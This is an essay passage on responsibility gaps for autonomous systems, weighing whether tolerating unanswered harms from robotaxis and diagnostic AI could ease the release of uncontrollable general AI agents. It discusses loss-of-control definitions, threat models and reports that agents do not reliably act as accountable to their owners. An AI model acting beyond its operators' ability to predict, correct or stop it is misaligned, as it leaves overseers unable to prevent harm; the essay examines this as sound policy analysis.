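# Whether accepting responsibility gaps for narrow AI systems eases the deployment of uncontrollable general agents

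## What a responsibility gap is, and which systems are in question

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and it would be unjust to blame anyone, because the system acted on its own. The term comes from the philosophy of technology, where writers have applied it to self-driving cars, weapons that select their own targets and programs that diagnose disease. They disagree about how much these gaps matter. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the literature, reports positions ranging from John Danaher's view that some gaps are desirable to Peter Königs's view that they are a mirage.

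Another worry is that if courts, lawmakers and the public get used to robotaxi harms that nobody answers for, they may later find it easier to let companies release general AI agents that nobody can control. Whether this worry is sound depends on what exactly people would be getting used to, since "responsibility" has several meanings.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person is responsible for what happened only if they had control over it, meaning they could choose freely among real alternatives, and knew the relevant facts. A driver who runs a red light while awake and sober meets both conditions. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel lacks control, and one whose brakes were cut overnight by a stranger lacks knowledge.

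For ordinary machines these conditions give a workable rule. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which named the problem, illustrates the rule with a candle. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes while burning. The dividing line is the operating manual, which for a candle is only a common understanding of what candles do. The operator learns from it how the device will behave, and control passes from the maker to the operator with that knowledge.

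A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, and Matthias's first everyday case is an elevator. High-rise office buildings already had elevator systems that analysed the traffic in the building and adapted to it. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, the system should start leaving idle cars there, and stop when the conference ends. It learns this by trial and error, so careful programming cannot remove the errors. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this wait. Even if there is a mathematical proof that waiting times approach the optimum in the long run, it does not rule out a single long wait. The operator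 could not have prevented the wait either, because a group of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building involves too many variables, changing too quickly, for a person to supervise in real time.

Another of Matthias's cases involves AIBO, a robot pet that Sony had been selling since 1999. Researchers had shown that it could learn new movements, for example when its built-in step did not suit a deep carpet. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk at home. It experiments a little and finds that galloping prolongs battery life by reducing friction with the ground. While galloping around the apartment, it collides with a small child and injures them. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. He does not answer within the example, but soon after he concludes that there is a growing class of machine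 actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for.

He attributed both cases to a gradual change in what programmers do. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program, explain it and fix it, and is responsible for any error in it. An engineer who trains a neural network can test its behaviour but cannot read what it has stored. If the network keeps learning while in use, the test results also go out of date. An agent that moves about, in an apartment or on the internet, may learn and act where its maker cannot observe it.

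Society must then either stop using such machines or live with a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not bridge. Matthias thought the first option unrealistic. He argued that traffic control, automated diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for simple programs that an engineer could verify, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. His argument relies heavily on this last claim, about what people want. The claim is plausible for a diagnostic program in a region without pathologists, but much less so for a galloping toy, which society could give up without much regret.

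The argument's other weak point is the knowledge condition. The manufacturer knows that elevators of this kind will sometimes strand people, even though it does not know that this one will strand this executive this morning. Matthias addresses this in two footnotes. In one, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual did not properly disclose the dangers. In the other, he argues that statistics do not usefully answer the question of responsibility, because even if 97 percent of elevators ran within one percent of their optimum, errors would still be possible. He seems to dismiss statistics too readily, since people often blame someone for running a known risk even when no one could have predicted when the harm would come or to whom. The objection is strongest where a developer releases a system knowing that nobody controls it, a case that looks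 more like a gap in control than a gap in responsibility.

Matthias expected the problem to grow because society was quickly coming to depend on more learning machines for more things. He warned of an "ever-widening responsibility gap" that threatens both the consistency of society's moral framework and the foundation of liability in law. This is the earliest hint of the worry about habit, but he does not say that tolerating one unanswered harm makes people readier to tolerate the next.

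He came closer to saying so in a 2023 interview for the Irish Times article *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*. He said the gap was turning into an "abyss" and people had grown used to daily events for which no one answers. But his examples were Apple's tax dispute with the European authorities and chemical companies that fend off regulation, and he had become more convinced that "AI is not our main problem". If he is right, people had this habit before robotaxis existed, and it will be hard to tell how much any further tolerance of harm caused by machines adds to it.

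### Blame, payment and duty

Da Silva cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap. There is a gap when something that counts as at least a minimal agent does harm, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be. A storm that destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions doesn't leave a gap, because a storm isn't even a minimal agent. The owner may want someone to blame, but nobody thinks anyone should be held responsible. The elevator and the robot pet arguably meet all three conditions. An elevator attendant who left a passenger standing for half an hour would have to answer for it, and so would a person who charged through an apartment and knocked over a child.

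Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before learning machines did, whenever so many people contributed to an outcome that none of them was clearly at fault. AI makes the problem worse by adding opacity and unpredictability. They also argue that Matthias described only one kind of gap, in culpability. They add two gaps in explanation, one among people generally and one between public agencies and citizens. The fourth gap is in forward-looking "active responsibility", and it arises when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

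An expert group that included Danaher and Santoni de Sio made a similar division in its advice to the European Commission on driverless vehicles. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes five forms of responsibility. Three of them bear directly on the worry about habit, and the case of the injured child shows how they differ.

There is a culpability gap if no one can fairly blame or punish anybody for the injury. Matthias's argument, if it works, establishes this gap. There is a compensation gap, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a liability gap, if no one can make anybody pay the family's medical bills. A legislature can close this gap without closing the first, by requiring the manufacturer or an insurance fund to pay for such injuries regardless of fault. There is an obligation gap if, before the accident, no one had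 the duty to prevent it, for instance by checking which gaits the robot might learn and whether they were safe around children. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a slightly milder condition, in which society agrees that somebody should take responsibility but it is unclear what must be done and by whom. In practice this can have the same result as an obligation gap, because people do little to prevent an accident when they each think the duty is someone else's.

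Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open, or even help to open it. Bonnefon and colleagues insist that insurance, or a manufacturer's readiness to pay for accidents, should never encourage anyone to neglect preventing harm. A company that has budgeted for payouts may well put less effort into avoiding crashes. Gaps in blame can also make people less careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people who can legitimately escape blame to have less incentive to take care, and victims to be less likely to receive compensation.

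Some philosophers think these lists put too much under one name. Da Silva reserves "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between the amount of blame, apology or explanation that a case seems to call for and the amount that good theories of responsibility allow. He argues that the other so-called gaps have different causes and that solving them would leave the mismatch in place. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further. It calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Da Silva's point is a good reason to always specify which gap is meant. The obligation gap is still just as important for the question of what comes after robotaxis, where prevention may matter much more than finding the right person to blame.

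To accept a responsibility gap is to use a system knowingly while leaving one of these gaps open, and quite different policies fit that description. A country might decline to blame the engineers of a robotaxi for a crash that nobody could have foreseen, while compensating the victims in full and holding the company to strict testing duties. Another might grant the company legal immunity and leave the victims to bear their own losses. Both countries have accepted a gap, but their citizens would probably form different habits as a result.

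### Narrow systems, general agents and control

A narrow system does one kind of task in a limited setting. For example, a robotaxi drives within its service area, and a recommender picks the next video or post for a user. A general agent pursues open-ended goals over many steps and across many kinds of task, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A system is uncontrollable if the people who run it cannot reliably predict, correct or stop it before serious harm occurs. Whether a system is narrow or general does not determine whether it is controllable.

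Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on separate scales for autonomy, how much they can affect the world, the complexity of their goals, and generality. The autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for vehicles, and runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous inside its service area, but it only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but cannot act on the answers has a wide range and little autonomy, so it is neither a narrow system nor a general agent.

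Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of the same underlying model can vary hugely with its tools and the environment it works in. A chatbot's model becomes a general agent when it is given a browser, a set of passwords and a long assignment. A legislature that accepts a responsibility gap for a chatbot may therefore be dealing with a different kind of system after the next software update.

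Matthias's elevator is narrow and hard to predict, but a caretaker can switch it off, and in the meantime it wastes time and money. It may therefore leave a responsibility gap without being uncontrollable. His robot pet is just as narrow, but if it starts to gallop without warning and the collision happens before a parent can reach the switch, it is uncontrollable for those few seconds. A general agent, by contrast, may be quite controllable if every consequential step has to wait for a person's approval.

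Official definitions of losing control differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, reserves the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that does grave damage in the ten minutes before its operators shut it down is uncontrollable in the sense used here, although it would not meet the report's definition of loss of control.

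Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, with some finding the worst outcomes implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as a possibility. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios weak, and treats this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that could enable them as models become more autonomous.

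The worry about habit does not depend on those estimates, because it concerns what people will permit. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and people who deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Tolerating harm that no one answers for would mainly affect the last condition. They also list liability for harms by AI agents as an unsolved problem, especially where several agents interact and investigators may struggle to establish when and how the failure occurred.

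The first question is whether leaving a responsibility gap open for a narrow system makes it more likely that someone will deploy an uncontrollable general agent. The second is whether anyone can distinguish, in principle, small gaps from catastrophic ones, where the harm is so large, widespread or irreversible that no responsible party could compensate for it. Answering one does not settle the other. Philosophers might draw a clear distinction that courts and companies gradually stop observing, or there might be no clear distinction and acceptance might still not spread to general agents.

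## The case for accepting some gaps

Matthias treated the responsibility gap as a drawback that society would have to accept in exchange for useful machines. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some gaps are part of the benefit. He argues that moral choices are often tragic, as he defines the term, and that people cope with tragic choices by deceiving themselves, delegating or taking responsibility, all of which have drawbacks. He also argues that machines reduce the drawbacks of delegation, but only if people leave some responsibility gaps open.

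### Machines and tragic choices

Danaher calls a choice tragic when two obligations conflict and deciding in favour of one does not cancel the other. He gives the example of a doctor who has two patients, aged 80 and 50, but the time and equipment to save only one. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma. They say nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both, or that she should save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life.

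Danaher borrows his answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A man who believes he married on a Friday, then learns it was a Saturday, simply drops the belief. But if he wants to spend the same summer in Aruba and in New York and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. In the same way, the doctor still feels that she owed something to the patient who died. Danaher adds that his argument may not need the dilemmas to be real in any deep sense, because people who are unsure how to rank freedom against well-being will feel the same regret.

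People often cope by pretending that there is no conflict, as when someone worries about the climate but keeps taking international flights. The pretence spares them distress and indecision, but it depends on ignoring the truth and may not last. Others delegate the decision, as when two farmers who cannot agree on a fair division of a field let an arbitrator divide it. Delegation settles the dispute but can shift the burden to someone else, such as the content moderators Danaher mentions, who look at traumatic posts so that Facebook's users don't have to. People who delegate too readily may also lose the ability to make moral decisions, and Danaher concedes that they could go from delegating tragic choices to delegating all choices. The remaining option is to make the choice and take responsibility for it. This is honest and builds character, but it exposes the person to guilt and punishment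 over a question that may have had no right answer.

A machine can take over a decision, such as how to divide a health budget, without feeling guilty about the hospital that loses out. But this relieves the managers who use it only if people accept the responsibility gap and don't blame the managers as if they had made the decision. Danaher thinks much of the benefit comes before any harm occurs, when officials no longer feel they must settle the dilemma themselves.

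The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that the managers lose no responsibility by delegating, because they chose to delegate. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated choice is not, which is why the farmers go to an arbitrator. He adds that sympathy for people who face such choices should make others slower to blame them. He also argues that perhaps nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a true dilemma, whether or not a machine is involved.

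That last reply may be Danaher's best, but it undermines the idea that he is defending a gap. On Himmelreich's test, a gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would be responsible. If no human would be, handing the choice to a machine creates no gap, and Danaher is only advising people not to assign blame that no one deserves. That may be good advice for hospitals, but it is a poor precedent for tolerating harm that someone would normally have to answer for.

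Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and warns against overinterpreting it. Even for these choices, he argues, people should delegate only when confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs involved. Before delegating, they should ask openly whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. If delegation causes significant harm that nobody anticipated, social insurance funds could compensate the victims without making any individual liable, though he does not make such funds a condition of delegating.

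The demand for confidence is in tension with another part of the article, where he says an opaque system is sometimes preferable because it doesn't force anyone to see how it made the trade-off. It is hard to be confident that a system engages with a trade-off when nobody can inspect that trade-off.

An uncontrollable general agent would fail the most important of these tests. An agent with a browser, a payment account and an open-ended assignment may make thousands of decisions, and its operators cannot reliably identify the few tragic ones in advance because they cannot reliably predict what it will do. They also cannot be confident that it is reliable across so many kinds of task, since a good record at booking travel is little evidence of how it would manage a company's accounts. If it goes wrong, they may not be able to stop it in time. The agent might meet the requirement of deliberation,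 since a parliament could openly debate its release. Insurance would help with a lost deposit or a wiped database, but not with catastrophic harm.

### What a safer machine can justify

Danaher's limits also exclude most robotaxi crashes. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has not weighed one life against another, so his argument gives no reason to leave no one answerable for the error. An argument from benefit might give one, and Simpson and Müller (2015) developed such an argument for autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. Much of it also applies to cars.

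Simpson and Müller start from what engineers owe the users of a bridge. The bridge has to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and they call this required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses after rain so heavy that it should occur only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

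Only statistics can show whether some products meet the standard. Suppose mefloquine, a malaria drug, should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is defective. If the overall rate stays within the limit, the company is not to blame for them, although it may still owe the patient compensation. Simpson and Müller use statistics to define the maker's obligations, whereas Matthias had dismissed statistics as little help in assigning responsibility.

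A robot that meets its tolerance level can therefore kill someone without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap" and accept it provided the risk to bystanders is lower with the robot than without it and as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller want a policy to be justifiable to each person it affects, so a lower total number of deaths is not enough. They take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people are put in more danger for the sake of the rest. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half. Expected deaths fall to 10, and nobody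 is worse off. They think a permissible robot has to distribute risk as the second policy does, at least where an equal reduction for everyone is not available.

Robotaxis have now driven enough to check whether they meet the condition of lower risk. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its own published comparison, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have been in 707 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the same areas would have had over those miles. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

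A company's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but there is independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles and reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

The averages combine cities with different results. IIHS found that the cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the last figure may be noise. If it held up over more miles, though, pointing to a lower average would not be an adequate reply to a complaint from people in Austin. The record also may not extend to other roads,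 since analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

The evidence is still strong enough that a ban on such cars would be hard to defend if its only basis were that nobody is to blame for some of their crashes. But the safety benefit doesn't justify leaving every gap open. Waymo could pay everyone its cars injure, and keep its engineers under strict duties to prevent crashes, without losing that benefit. The benefit justifies a compensation gap only if a duty to pay would keep the cars off the road, and the crash figures contain no evidence of that.

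The argument from benefit gives even less support to an uncontrollable general agent. A robotaxi can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. An agent that can take on almost any task has no such baseline, and nobody can estimate its failure rate from a few familiar tasks. Simpson and Müller also say the tolerance level is sometimes "strict", meaning that no failure is permissible, usually because the consequences would be too serious.

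They do not think a machine's autonomy excuses the people who deploy it, either. A commander who arms children is responsible for the killings that follow, even though the children make some of their own decisions, and so is a commander who deploys nearly autonomous robots. They accept a gap only for simpler machines, which they tentatively define as those that cannot revise the goals their programmers set.

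Simpson and Müller expect the horror of killer robots to fade with familiarity, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and they see no good moral reason to object to this. People who fear that acceptance of responsibility gaps will spread would make the same prediction, but it would worry them. However, Simpson and Müller want governments to license each type of robot only after thorough testing, and this safeguard does not depend on people staying horrified.

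### The cost of insisting on a culprit

Leaving a responsibility gap open can be fairer than blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an accident can fall on someone who had little control over the automated system that caused it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in such cases absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

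On March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at more than 40 miles an hour, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2018). The software had failed to classify her as something to avoid. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, did not see her in time, and police found that Vasquez had been streaming video on her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks and resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but did charge Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

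The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she was apparently not doing it, so some of the blame was fair. It seems less fair that she alone faced prosecution, since Uber built the software and relied on her to catch its mistakes.

Danaher cites Elish's work as a warning that rushing to fill gaps could do more harm than good. But when prosecutors blame the wrong person, her work supports trying to blame the right one at least as well as it supports leaving the gap open. In Tempe, prosecutors could have looked further up the company. A moral crumple zone is a reason to leave the gap open only where there is no better candidate for blame.

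Sometimes no one is at fault for the harm an AI system causes. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's article for the law site Jotwell, was reminded of an argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars. After a deadly crash, the person behind the wheel would blame themselves for not intervening, even if no human could have reacted quickly enough.

### Arguments for filling the gaps

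List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a much less tolerant conclusion by comparing AI systems with companies. A company pursues goals of its own and can do harm for which its employees are only partly to blame. If people held only the employees responsible, no one would answer for the rest of the harm, just as no one answers for storm damage. List thinks the company itself should answer for it. He sees the same problem in autonomous machines and argues that regulators should allow them in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, is fit to bear responsibility for what it does. Otherwise companies could delegate risky decisions to software and escape liability by blaming it.

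A system would qualify in its own right only if it could make moral judgements and act on them, had the information it needed and controlled its own choices. List did not think existing systems met this standard. Until they do, a licence would depend on people agreeing to take on full responsibility, perhaps backed by assets or insurance.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill gaps only by applying independently justified norms of group responsibility, so AI would need no special rule.

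Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, side with List against Simpson and Müller. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic program with a better record than his rates it as benign, so he defers to the program and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think that nobody is fully to blame for the death, but that the hospital, its staff and the developers should each volunteer to accept part of the responsibility. If they refuse, clinicians may grow complacent and approve the program's recommendations without checking them, and developers may grow callous about the people their product harms. This resembles the worry about habit, although Lang and colleagues offer no data and rely on what seems likely about professional character.

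List's position is closer to Danaher's than his rule suggests. Where it is unrealistic to make a system responsible, he says, strict liability may be appropriate, so the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. Like Danaher's social insurance, this would close the compensation gap but leave the culpability gap open. Strict liability also gives owners a reason to prevent injuries, because they pay for each one. A public insurance fund provides that incentive only if its rules make dangerous operators contribute more.

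Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, raises a more basic objection to Peter Königs's position. Königs grants that autonomous machines may create responsibility gaps, though only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, and he sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne finds this contradictory. He argues that responsibility is good because it lets people direct blame and punishment in ways that discourage harm, and a gap is its absence, so anyone who admits there is a responsibility gap also admits there is a problem. In the same way, nobody can call an event a calamity and add that it bothers no one. Königs had anticipated the point, and says that if the definition of a gap includes being a problem, he would simply deny that such gaps exist, which Champagne would regard as progress.

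The objection works against indifference but not against every kind of acceptance. A patient can consistently agree to an operation with painful side effects and still call the pain a problem. Simpson and Müller call the deaths they would permit tragic but accept them because the alternative is more deaths. Danaher is more vulnerable to the objection because he says we should welcome some gaps, but he too takes the drawbacks of delegation into account. Champagne's argument also relies on a very strong notion of autonomy, in which a robot's decisions have no causal link to what its makers did. Few robotaxi crashes would fit that description, because engineers can often trace a failure to the training data or the sensors.

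### Three ways to accept a gap

"Accepting" a responsibility gap can mean withholding blame, leaving victims uncompensated or granting someone legal immunity, and a policy can do any one of these without the others. Danaher, like Simpson and Müller, therefore accepts less than it may seem. In Tempe, Herzberg's family received a settlement and the company was not prosecuted, while the backup driver was blamed.

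Danaher defends withholding blame, both in advance and afterwards, from people who hand a tragic choice to a reliable machine. He suggests insurance funds so that victims can still be compensated. Simpson and Müller likewise accept that a drug company may owe compensation for side effects that are not its fault.

It is harder to say whether Danaher's argument supports immunity. He favours greater use of public compensation funds in place of traditional liability, and if a fund replaced lawsuits altogether, the company that built the machine might never have to pay, which would be close to immunity in practice. But he proposes these funds for harm that nobody anticipated, after an open decision to delegate, and he wants society to do its best to stop people from using tragic choices as a cover for dodging responsibility. He gives no argument for protecting a company that skipped these steps.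 Crootof notes in her review that he is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so a legislator who cited him in support of a law shielding AI companies from lawsuits would be applying an argument mainly about blame to a question of liability.

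## The argument that acceptance spreads, premise by premise

According to the normalization argument, accepting responsibility gaps for narrow systems makes the deployment of uncontrollable general agents more likely. If this is right, we would expect steps such as a legislator stretching Danaher's argument from blame to liability. Matthias warned of a widening gap, Lang and colleagues feared that professionals would grow complacent, and legal scholars have worked out how one decision can make another more likely. But nobody seems to have combined these ideas into a single argument about general agents.

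*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also links responsibility gaps to AI agents, but in the opposite order. It warns that responsibility for these agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", and that their rapid deployment could create a flood of activity with no responsible entity behind it. In the normalization argument, gaps from robotaxis and diagnostic programs come first and help to bring about the deployment of agents.

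### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People accept responsibility gaps for narrow systems.
2. This acceptance changes law, attitudes or institutions.
3. The change also covers general agents, or makes them easier to release.
4. Some of the agents that companies release as a result are uncontrollable.
5. The added expected harm outweighs the benefit of accepting the gaps.

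Premise 1 is false if somebody answers for the harm in practice. It is also easy to overstate, because a state may leave only the culpability gap open. If Königs is right that the gaps do not exist, there is nothing to accept, but the worry would remain, because people who wrongly believed that nobody could be responsible might excuse companies just as readily.

Acceptance might also change nothing, which would refute premise 2. Matthias's later remarks support this possibility, since he thinks people had already grown used to companies that answer to nobody. The best evidence would be finding no difference in later statutes, verdicts or opinion polls between places that accepted a gap and similar places that did not. The places would have to be very similar. Jefferson (2014) points out in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, that the absence of a slide in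 one society does not refute a prediction about another with different politics.

Premise 3 fails if the change stays within robotaxi law. Legislatures could write separate rules for agents and keep them when companies ask for the same treatment as carmakers. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) proposes one such rule, an "answerability chain" that leads from anything an agent does in public back to the person who authorised it. The premise also fails if companies would release the same agents anyway, for instance to keep up with competitors. Where no law forbids an agent, its developer can release it without anyone's approval. Acceptance would therefore have to work mostly by removing obstacles, for example by causing a proposed ban to fail or making a lawsuit seem not worth bringing.

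Operators could refute premise 4 by showing that they can reliably predict, correct or stop these agents before serious harm occurs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people tend to hold an agent's owner responsible, but that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But incomplete control is a much weaker condition than uncontrollability, because an agent that often surprises its developer may still stop when told to.

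Any additional agents released because of a weaker liability regime are likely to be more dangerous than average, which supports the argument. Liability should deter developers most when they expect large payouts, so developers would have released the safe agents under a stricter regime too.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on how large the feared harm is and how much acceptance raises its probability. Working that out takes some arithmetic, but the first question is what kind of connection between robotaxis and agents the argument relies on.

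### Logical and causal slopes

A slippery slope argument opposes a first step by claiming that it makes a worse later step more likely or harder to oppose. Jefferson distinguishes logical slopes from empirical ones, which are causal. On a logical slope, anyone who accepts the first step is committed to the last, because there is no principled difference between them. Her example is John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that the same judgement could justify killing patients who cannot ask.

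The logical version of the normalization argument starts from Matthias's reasoning. If a robotaxi's maker escapes blame simply because nobody controlled the car, then the maker of an agent that nobody controls should escape it too, perhaps more easily. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the same reasoning about lack of control to general agents, but it describes the problem without recommending that anyone accept it.

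Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, thinks that only logical slopes should be called slippery slopes. On his account, taking the first step means giving up a principle that people will need to resist later steps. For robotaxis, the principle might be that whoever deploys an autonomous machine must answer for the harm it does. A legislature that had abandoned this principle for cars could not consistently invoke it against general agents.

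It could invoke a different one, however, since an uncontrollable agent does not meet the conditions on which Danaher, like Simpson and Müller, accepts a gap. The logical slope is therefore a problem for people who accept gaps only because nobody was in control, but not for more careful defenders who set such conditions. Someone who is sure that the agent's maker must answer for a disaster may also reason in the other direction and conclude that the robotaxi's maker should answer for a crash.

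A cruder logical slope relies on small differences. A robotaxi that also delivers parcels differs little from an ordinary robotaxi, one that also takes orders for the parcels differs little from that, and so on until the system runs an entire shop. If no single addition matters, the argument goes, the last system must be as acceptable as the first. Jefferson reports wide agreement that arguments of this form are invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, so the exact figure is arbitrary, but it does not follow that all speeds are equally safe.

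A causal slippery slope can exist even when the two decisions can be clearly distinguished. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which someone might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, likewise require only that the first decision make the later one more likely. The later decision need not become inevitable, or even probable.

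This answers the most common reply to slope arguments, that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later. In a later article, *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo (2007) object that the reply is ambiguous about who "we" are, since different people may make the later decision. They borrow Bernard Williams's contrast between reasonable distinctions, for which someone can give a sensible argument, and effective distinctions, which people can defend as a matter of social or psychological fact. A philosopher may be able to explain exactly why a robotaxi differs from an agent with a payment account, but a committee facing a lobbyist's amendment may still vote as though there were no difference.

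Hinton would call this an ordinary argument from bad consequences, which needs evidence like any other. The label matters little to a legislator, but Hinton is right about the evidence, because a causal slippery slope argument needs a mechanism that plausibly operates in the given case, whereas a logical one can be assessed by reasoning alone.

### Volokh's mechanisms

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes several such mechanisms, and four of them could plausibly connect robotaxis to general agents.

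**Lowered costs.** His example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 percent want cameras but no face recognition or permanent archive, and 60 percent want all of it, but 30 percent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A direct vote on the full system fails with 42 percent. A vote on simple cameras passes with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition. Nobody's opinion of surveillance has changed, but the voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they most disliked.

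The AI equivalent of the cameras might be a no-fault insurance scheme for robotaxis that replaces lawsuits. The state would hire claims officers, set up a fund and create a process for disputes. If a developer later asked for the same protection for general agents, the legislature might need to change only a definition, and people who had opposed such a scheme as too expensive might stop objecting. The saving would be partial, though, because the fund's actuaries could learn very little from years of car crash data about what to charge for an agent that can empty a bank account.

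**Equal treatment.** Some voters may oppose an exemption but, once one group has it, prefer extending it to others over treating the groups unequally. Volokh imagines people who oppose school vouchers but would rather extend them to religious schools than see the state discriminate between religious and secular ones. He thinks something similar happened in the Netherlands, where courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. The courts later extended this to doctors whose patients were suffering unbearably but were not terminally ill, and then to a doctor who helped a woman whose suffering came from the death of her two sons.

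If a law shielded robotaxi makers from lawsuits over unforeseeable crashes, developers of general agents, such as one that manages deliveries, could demand the same protection. Judges might also grow reluctant to enforce the distinction between narrow and general systems, especially if an update let a robotaxi's software book hotels. But what spreads depends on what the first law grants. If it guarantees compensation to everyone a robotaxi injures, people injured by agents could demand the same, which would narrow the responsibility gap.

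**Attitudes that follow the law.** People often take the fact that something is legal as evidence that it is right. Volokh thinks this can be reasonable, since nobody has time to study every question and legislatures and courts do consult experts. But people tend to remember the permission and forget its conditions. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let police record without a warrant the numbers a person dialled, reasoning partly that telephone customers knew the company kept such records for its own purposes. When Congress debated the tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, both sides mostly accepted the telephone ruling as correct, and the debate left out that part of the Court's reasoning.

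A statute might excuse robotaxi makers from blame only if their cars had proved safer than human drivers. Twenty years later, people might remember only that makers are not to blame for what autonomous machines do, and apply that to agents with no safety record. Volokh expects this effect to be larger on complicated questions where few people have firm views, which describes liability for AI fairly well. He expects it to be smaller where the public sees a law as a favour to a special interest, and many people might see immunity for robotaxi companies that way.

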